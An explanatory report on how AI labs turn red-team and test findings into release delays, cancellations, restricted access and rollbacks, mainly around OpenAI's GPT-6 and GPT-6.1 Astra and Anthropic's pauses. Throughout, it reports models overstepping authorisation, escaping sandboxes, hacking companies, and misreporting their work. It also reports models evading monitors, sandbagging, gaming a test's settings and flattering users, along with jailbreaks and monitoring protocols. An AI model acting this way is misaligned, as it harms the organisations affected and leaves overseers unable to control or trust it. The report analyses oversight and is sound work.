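# How AI labs use red-team findings to justify holding back or withdrawing models, and what outsiders can learn from them

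## What red-teaming, release holds and rollbacks are

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail, or to misuse it, before a real opponent does. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), red-team their models before release and often afterwards. In 2025 and 2026 they increasingly gave the results as a reason for delaying, cancelling, restricting or withdrawing a model. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous to release (Bau, 2026, *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*).

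Most outsiders hear about a decision to hold back or withdraw a model through a short company statement and the news stories based on it. How much they can learn depends on what the testers did and found, and what the company then decided, but news stories often don't distinguish between these.

### Red teams and what they do

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending red teams against its own classified computer systems. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted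 what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

A red team usually starts with a harm an AI model might do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and tries to make it happen. Its members rephrase a forbidden request, spread it over several innocent-looking messages, or give the model tools and a simulated computer network and watch what it does there. When something works, they write down how to repeat it. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) say that red-teaming is defined by imitating a realistic attacker, and point out that real attackers target the weakest part of a whole system, which may not be the AI model. Majumdar and colleagues complain that much AI red-teaming instead concentrates on the model alone, and that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results. Two labs can therefore both say that they "red-teamed" a model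 after doing very different amounts of work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare two models. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health questions, the 7 October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna (the model behind free ChatGPT) scored 50.4 out of 100 and the 29 October version scored 48.2, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). A red team has no fixed list of tasks. Its members adapt their approach to what the model has just done, and the outcome depends on their skill, time and access. A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one, because a different team might have succeeded. In practice the two methods overlap, since testers who find a weakness can build a scenario around it, run it many times and report a rate.

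Red-teamers may be the lab's own staff, as in the internal tests that led OpenAI to drop its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Labs also bring in specialists. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do), SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Government institutes also red-team models, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Independent hackers do so at events like DEF CON or on their own. Insiders can test an unfinished model with its protections switched off, whereas independent hackers can normally test only finished models that the lab has released.

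An accident during testing is different from a red-team finding. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such accidents from the summer of 2026. During cybersecurity testing by the startup Irregular, a misconfiguration let Meta's model Muse reach the internet, and it hacked another company. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and determined that Claude had hacked three organisations. Incidents like these formed the background to the release decisions of that autumn, but in some cases the company has said they did not cause its decision.

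### Capability, behaviour and safeguard findings

A capability finding is a result showing that a model can do something dangerous. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could discover new security holes and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A lab cannot easily train away such an ability, because defenders use the same skill as attackers to find the holes they want to close. But it can control who uses the ability and for what, by limiting access to selected users, screening requests, and guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft.

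A behaviour finding shows that a model tends to act badly, whatever its user intended. AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rate as 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have suspected a simulation, so the figures do not predict how often customers would see this behaviour.

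Screening out malicious users does little to prevent a problem of this sort, because an honest request can trigger it. The remedy is to retrain the model, restrict what it may do without asking, or monitor it more closely. Retraining has drawbacks. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent in finishing tasks, and had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. Withholding the model from the public is only a partial remedy, since the lab's own employees may keep using it. For that reason, Anthropic limited internal use of one of its models in 2026 while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

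A safeguard finding concerns how well the protections around a model resist misuse. The usual protection is a classifier, a smaller, separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as Johnson reports. A lab can respond to such a finding by fixing the safeguard without changing the model, but the fix may never be complete. Sinha and colleagues note that small code changes fix many ordinary software bugs, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix; researchers have studied the doctored images that fool image classifiers for over a decade with little progress. They recommend layers of defence that make an attack harder to carry out. A lab that can't fully fix a safeguard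 has to decide how much resistance is enough, and when it says "we fixed it", it may mean only that the known attacks no longer work.

The seriousness of each kind of finding also depends on the other two. A weak classifier matters much more if the model it guards can hack into a bank than if the model can do no serious harm. When an announcement mentions only "safety concerns", readers can't tell which kind of problem the lab had, so they can't judge whether the remedy it describes fits.

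### Safety frameworks and system cards

Labs use documents called safety frameworks to set out in advance which findings should have which consequences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development, and must halt development until it has specified safeguards that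 would meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

These thresholds all concern capability. The 2025 framework lists some tendencies, such as undermining safeguards or deliberately underperforming on tests, as subjects for research and extra scrutiny, but it assigns them no High or Critical level. A lab that holds back a model because of its behaviour may therefore be applying a standard it has not published in the same detail.

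Frameworks also differ in how strictly they bind labs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that the third version of Anthropic's framework contains no check a model must pass before release. That is a hostile reading, but it is a fair reason not to assume that every framework works like OpenAI's.

A system card is the technical report that a lab publishes with a model, describing the tests, the results and the safeguards. The framework sets the rule beforehand, and the card gives the lab's account of how a particular model measured up. Labs also issue addenda when they update a model. In the addendum for the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI rated the model at High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and acknowledged that it made more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier. Infobae noted that OpenAI showed those errors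 only in a chart, without printing the numbers. Each lab decides how much detail to put in its cards. Cards normally accompany a release, so a model that a lab cancels may never get one, and outsiders may have the least to read about the models that a lab judged unfit.

### Delays, cancellations, restricted access, rollbacks and recalls

A release hold is a decision about a model that is not yet generally available. It takes one of three forms:

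- In a delay, the lab still means to release the model, but later.
- In a cancellation, the lab gives up releasing that version, though it may reuse the work in another.
- With restricted access, the lab lets selected users have the model and keeps it from everyone else. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills.

A rollback withdraws a model or update that people are already using, often by restoring the earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users, who had been posting screenshots of its replies. A recall is a rollback ordered by an authority outside the lab. Anthropic, for example, disabled its model Claude Fable 5 under a US government directive quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving a government agency standing power to block or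 pull models that pose unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Most cases that people call rollbacks are release holds on models the public never had. Outsiders can check a lab's reasons more easily when a model has been public. Millions of people had used ChatGPT by the time OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, and they could show each other what was wrong with the update. Outsiders can test a model that was never released only if the lab gives them access.

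Coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how loosely these terms are used. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called this a delay. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, used "pulls", which suggests the model was already available. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* left open whether the model might still come, while The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) treated the decision as final. "Cancellation" fits best, because the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, drawing on the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, reported that OpenAI had dropped this version but would build later GPT-6 models on the same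 base. Another GPT-6 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by late November, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reviewed it in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Pausing training is a separate decision from holding back a release, though reporters often conflate the two. In the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models because an agent that was supposed to work offline had reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI said that the model in that incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The company therefore paused training and cancelled the model for different reasons.

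Some reports also confused the separate measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. Amodei's essay said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones) until its misuse classifiers improved, limited the internal use of one model, and delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the paused releases from the delayed training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* focused on the training. But Johnson applied the six-week delay to the public release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported the training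 delay under a headline about a release.

The six weeks refer to the training delay. In the passage that Johnson himself quotes, the pause in releases has a condition for ending but no end date. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, which he presented as a precaution, whereas the pause in releases was based on a safeguard finding. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have mistaken the training delay for a response to a failed test.

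### Main cases, 2019 to 2026

The list is a selection, and the dates are those of the announcement or withdrawal.

- **2019:** OpenAI holds back GPT-2 as too dangerous (release hold).
- **April 2025:** OpenAI withdraws a flattering update to GPT-4o (rollback).
- **April 2026:** Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking skills (restricted access).
- **June 2026:** Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 on the order of the US government (recall).
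- **28 September 2026:** OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of its behaviour (cancellation).
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic discloses that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve (delay).

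## How a test result leads to a held release

When a test produces a worrying result, the lab still has to decide what it means and what to do about it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides and on what evidence. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical under the framework, and the company published enough about the process for outsiders to follow most of it.

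The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have been in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the 1 September post that gave the model its rating, still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

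### From the test to the decision

OpenAI describes the process in roughly this order:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They use its strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses, because they want to know how much a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They compare the scores with "indicative thresholds", which are scores that OpenAI has chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
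3. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or tests by an outside organisation.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and match each with safeguards. A Safeguards Report describes how well these work and how much risk remains.
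5. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
6. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, decides.

A model may go through the later steps several times. If the group wants better safeguards, staff build them and test again while the model stays unreleased. The group can also start this work before anyone has formally determined that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI begins preparing safeguards once a model looks likely to cross one.

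### Who can overrule whom

The Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and selects the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one.

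Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote. Outside experts may give the group an opinion if it asks for one, and employees may report suspected violations. The chief executive and the board can therefore decide whether to keep or lift a release hold.

The quality of the advice also depends on the people who run the tests, and OpenAI reorganised that work shortly before the Astra decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still exists.

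In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that an internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can't tell from this statement whether the group first asked for changes or whether any member disagreed.

### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models other than Astra had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was tightening the security of its research computers afterward when it got the first worrying results from Astra.

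On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better encryption of the model's weights. It also set up automated monitors to read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, whenever the model worked as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

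*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company gave no date for resuming. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said the work would stay on hold for as long as it took to meet the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Those requirements included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated added roughly 20 per cent to the computing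 power needed to run a model.

Astra's test results explain only part of this slowdown, and it is hard to say how large a part. In the August post, OpenAI named both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons, and it later linked the two-week training pause to the incident. Most likely, the incident caused the training pause, the test results caused the extra restrictions on Astra, and both made OpenAI more cautious about its largest run.

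OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had given no release date beforehand, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was. They also had only two days to question the rating before the release.

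The safeguards had to address both people using Astra for attacks and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI tried to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse, putting classifiers around it and applying stricter limits to accounts that looked risky. It also restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To prevent harmful actions by Astra itself, OpenAI relied on training the model to stay within its instructions and on a monitor that can pause or end a task. In OpenAI's own tests of refusals and of responses to bait, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

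OpenAI then attacked these protections again. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks, but automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added fixes for them. Four outside red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI judged that the weaknesses it knew about were under control, but acknowledged that testing of the fixes was continuing, so the retest was not conclusive.

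OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without getting caught, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is a reasonable argument for release, but it relies more on the model behaving well when its behaviour has become harder to check.

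### The evidence for the Critical rating

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, with no human involvement, find flaws unknown to the software's makers ("zero-days") in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them ("exploits") at every level of severity. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

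Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench is its most eye-catching result but the least useful one. ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build an exploit. It earns credit for 16 stages of progress, and full credit if any of its five attempts lets it run code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. But the Critical threshold refers to unknown flaws, and Astra may have seen some of these known ones in its training data. On one task it failed to exploit the given flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated.

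To get around this problem, OpenAI built its own test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and wrote far less text in doing so. Without being asked, it also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit, which is closer to what the threshold describes. Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, had 22 targets modelled on the kind of software OpenAI uses in its own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

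The strongest evidence comes from assessments that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to it, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way, within 12 hours, to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

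Results from Irregular, the security startup that also tests models for OpenAI, are less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which involve attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published these results next to its own without explaining the difference. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or its testers may have given the model less time or help. OpenAI has withheld the names and settings of the products Astra broke into because they may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of targets.

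OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra met. The published tests leave little doubt that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-defined products without guidance. It is debatable whether that amounts to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", and OpenAI left out severity levels when it summarised its finding. OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating in a borderline case, which placed more obligations on the company.

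### The logic of "cannot rule out"

OpenAI had tested Astra and failed to show that it was below the threshold, and it acted on that failure. Its statement of 7 August was not a finding that the model was dangerous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. But on 18 August, two weeks before the classification, Fortune wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk.

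A lab might act only once it has shown that a model is over the threshold, or it might act unless it has shown that the model is under it. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the tests are inconclusive. The case for the second, stricter rule depends on how much is lost through each kind of mistake. Suppose that extra protection causes a loss of C whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents a loss of H if it is. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, protection is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H. If H is 20 times C, the lab should act at any probability above 5 per cent, even though it would then often be adding protection to a model that is probably harmless.

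OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, for the same reason that a failed red-team attack proves less than a successful one. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, monitors of its reasoning mostly failed to notice, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this on its own. The tests gave no sign that Astra had done so unprompted, but a low score from a model with this ability is less reassuring than low scores used to be.

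The biology tests in the same system card show how much the rule can matter. Astra correctly answered 63 per cent of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the cut-off of 80 per cent. But it had refused many of the questions, and a user who got past the refusals might have received correct answers. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90 per cent. With that adjustment, Astra passed the cut-off on three of four tests, two of which OpenAI thought might have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI rated the model High in biology as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

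Anthropic had used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These combined stronger security against theft of the model's weights with measures to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had been able to rule out a need for these protections in earlier models but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model was capable enough to need them. It said it could still rule out a need for the next level up. Because the protections were ready, Anthropic released the model with them and kept studying the question. OpenAI's protections were not ready on 7 August, so the same reasoning led to a delay.

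OpenAI had also been moving towards this approach for some time. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it said it was planning as though every new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. Scores on its hacking exercises had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for a coding model that November. When capabilities improve that fast, a lab that waits for proof that a model has reached High may not get it until the model is in use.

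### Where judgement comes in

The framework's rules leave OpenAI a good deal of freedom at almost every step. The Critical threshold depends on words like "many" and "hardened", which OpenAI doesn't define with numbers. OpenAI published the score that would count as a warning sign on the biology tests, but it published Astra's cybersecurity results without saying what score would have meant Critical. Readers therefore can't tell how far the model exceeded the threshold, or whether an earlier model came close.

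People have already disagreed about what the framework requires. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI also picks the tests. Before it rated Astra, it retired the two cybersecurity benchmarks it had used to judge whether models were High, because newer models were scoring near the maximum. It replaced two of its three tests for Critical biology, and introduced three new ones with cut-offs that it called preliminary and based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It had good reasons for these changes. In one of the old biology tests, some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many answers were correct. OpenAI also said that it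 had begun working on replacements before it tested Astra. Still, a lab that changes its tests and sets new cut-offs while preparing a release can influence the verdict, even unintentionally.

The largest judgement is probably whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe. The advisory group weighs the model's abilities, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI published a summary of the Safeguards Report for Astra and kept the rest internal, partly because the details could help attackers. That precaution is sensible, but outsiders see only the conclusion and some of the evidence, not the group's reasoning.

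The rule about halting development also gives OpenAI discretion. It only requires the company to have "specified" safeguards for a Critical model. Read literally, this means the halt can end once OpenAI has written down what the safeguards should be, although a separate rule requires sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI's April 2025 document gave detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical. When OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August 2026, outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the new controls against.

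OpenAI can also change the framework. As with a release, the advisory group reviews the proposal and the leadership decides. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported at the time in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In that version, OpenAI also stated that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update. On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated and cleared Astra, apparently under the old text.

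OpenAI's freedom means that outsiders learn less from "we followed our framework" than they might think, because a more lenient decision could often have followed the framework too. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused its freedom. With Astra, it chose the higher rating and accepted extra burdens. The same freedom allows it to hold back a model for reasons the thresholds don't cover, as it did weeks later with GPT-6.1 Astra.

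### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself more freedom of this kind. According to Axios, it updated its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to remove a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic explained that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put protections in place while others carried on without strong ones.

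The argument against pausing alone assumes that rivals will keep going. If they do, a pause by one careful company doesn't prevent dangerous models from being built, and makes it more likely that a less careful company builds them first. The objection doesn't apply if all the leading companies pause together, and Anthropic's call for a global pause in AI development in June 2026 was consistent with this.

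Critics can object that every company can make the same argument about every other, in which case nobody ever pauses. The complaint that the policy lacks a release check also carries more weight now that the commitment to pause is gone too. Anthropic could have dealt with careless rivals less drastically by adding an exception to its commitment, similar to the one in OpenAI's framework. That framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic might reply that its position would already be damaged by the time a rival had released such a model.

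The Astra delay was a small test of the argument. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in mid-August, days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI slowed down anyway and released Astra less than three weeks later. So a company can pause alone without dropping out of the race, at least for a few weeks and for part of its work. The delay offers little evidence about a pause of six months or a year, where Anthropic's worry would be strongest.

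Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that what matters is whether labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for labs to verify a model's alignment internally. A binding commitment is meant to protect against that pressure. Anthropic could still pause without one, as it did in November 2026, but it set the terms itself.

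## What labs say when they hold back or withdraw a model

OpenAI published a long system card when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, 25 days later and gave journalists a short statement from Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

To judge a lab's decision to hold back or withdraw a model, an outsider needs answers to eight questions. What did the model do wrong, or what danger did it pose? Which test showed this? How many times did the testers run that test? How did another model do on the same test (the baseline)? What result would have been good enough (the pass mark)? Who did the testing? What will the lab do about the problem? What has to happen before the lab releases the model?

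The answers are more useful together. Without a rate, "the model misreported its work" could describe one bad run in five or one in five thousand. A rate of 20 per cent is less alarming if the model already on sale has a rate of 30 per cent. AISI gave a nearly full set of answers for its supply-chain attack tests of GPT-6 Astra, reporting a named behaviour, a rate and a comparison with an earlier model. Labs have usually disclosed much less about the models they hold back.

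### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

Jain named two regressions. CBS News reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, had more detail. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model used outside tools and services without asking permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

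The two problems are worse together. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to fix a program and run the tests, but the agent lacks the password it needs to run them. An agent that exceeds its authorisation might find and use a colleague's password, while one that misreports its work might skip the tests and tell the user they passed. If an agent uses the password and hides this from the user, the user can't object.

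Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which OpenAI means giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. OpenAI said it still had to find the cause, but one plausible explanation is training. If a lab rewards a model for finishing tasks, the model learns to get around obstacles. Some obstacles are accidental, such as a broken link, and others are deliberate limits, such as a missing permission. A model that has learned to get around accidental obstacles may also get around deliberate limits.

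The trade-off explains the problem with scope better than the problem with honesty, because a persistent agent can still tell its user exactly what it did. Training that rewarded work for merely looking finished might produce both faults, but Jain did not offer that explanation. Jain also did not quantify either side of the trade-off, so outsiders don't know how much obedience OpenAI would have given up or how much persistence it would have gained.

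It also isn't clear how serious the dishonesty was. News reports based on the Journal's story call the model more "deceptive" than its predecessor, but Jain's quoted words refer only to how it "communicates back to the user". A model might leave out a failed step, report work it hadn't done, or deliberately hide an action the user would forbid. Better instructions about what to report might fix the omissions, but deliberate concealment would be far more worrying because the lab relies partly on the model's own account of its work.

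According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI set no date for this and described no retest. Jain said that development inside the company had to be safe too, but used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for models that OpenAI ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would keep testing the model internally, and that the recent incidents with runaway agents had mostly come from internal evaluations, not from customers. Cancelling the release therefore protected customers but did little about the risk from internal evaluations, where most of the known incidents had occurred. For that risk, OpenAI relied on the isolation and monitoring it had introduced over the summer.

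### Whether OpenAI has published any figures since

OpenAI appears to have published no test figures for GPT-6.1 Astra by early December 2026, though it has had several good opportunities.

The first came a day after the cancellation, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports some of the safety results. In a stress test of how safely models use a computer, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.4 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5 per cent of cases, compared with 64.4 per cent. OpenAI also gave figures for "Astra" of 2.4 and 17.4 per cent respectively. These were evidently for the GPT-6 Astra already on sale, but could be mistaken for the cancelled model's. OpenAI therefore had a way to measure whether models respect limits,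 but it did not publish a result for the model it had just cancelled for ignoring them.

On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of the generation. The addendum has sections on respecting warnings and on deceiving users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page lists this addendum among its recent documents, but no card for GPT-6.1 Astra.

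OpenAI mentioned the cancelled model again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), writing that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It had also begun to require safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. This explanation is vaguer than Jain's statement, and "more time" suggests a delay, whereas OpenAI had dropped the model in September.

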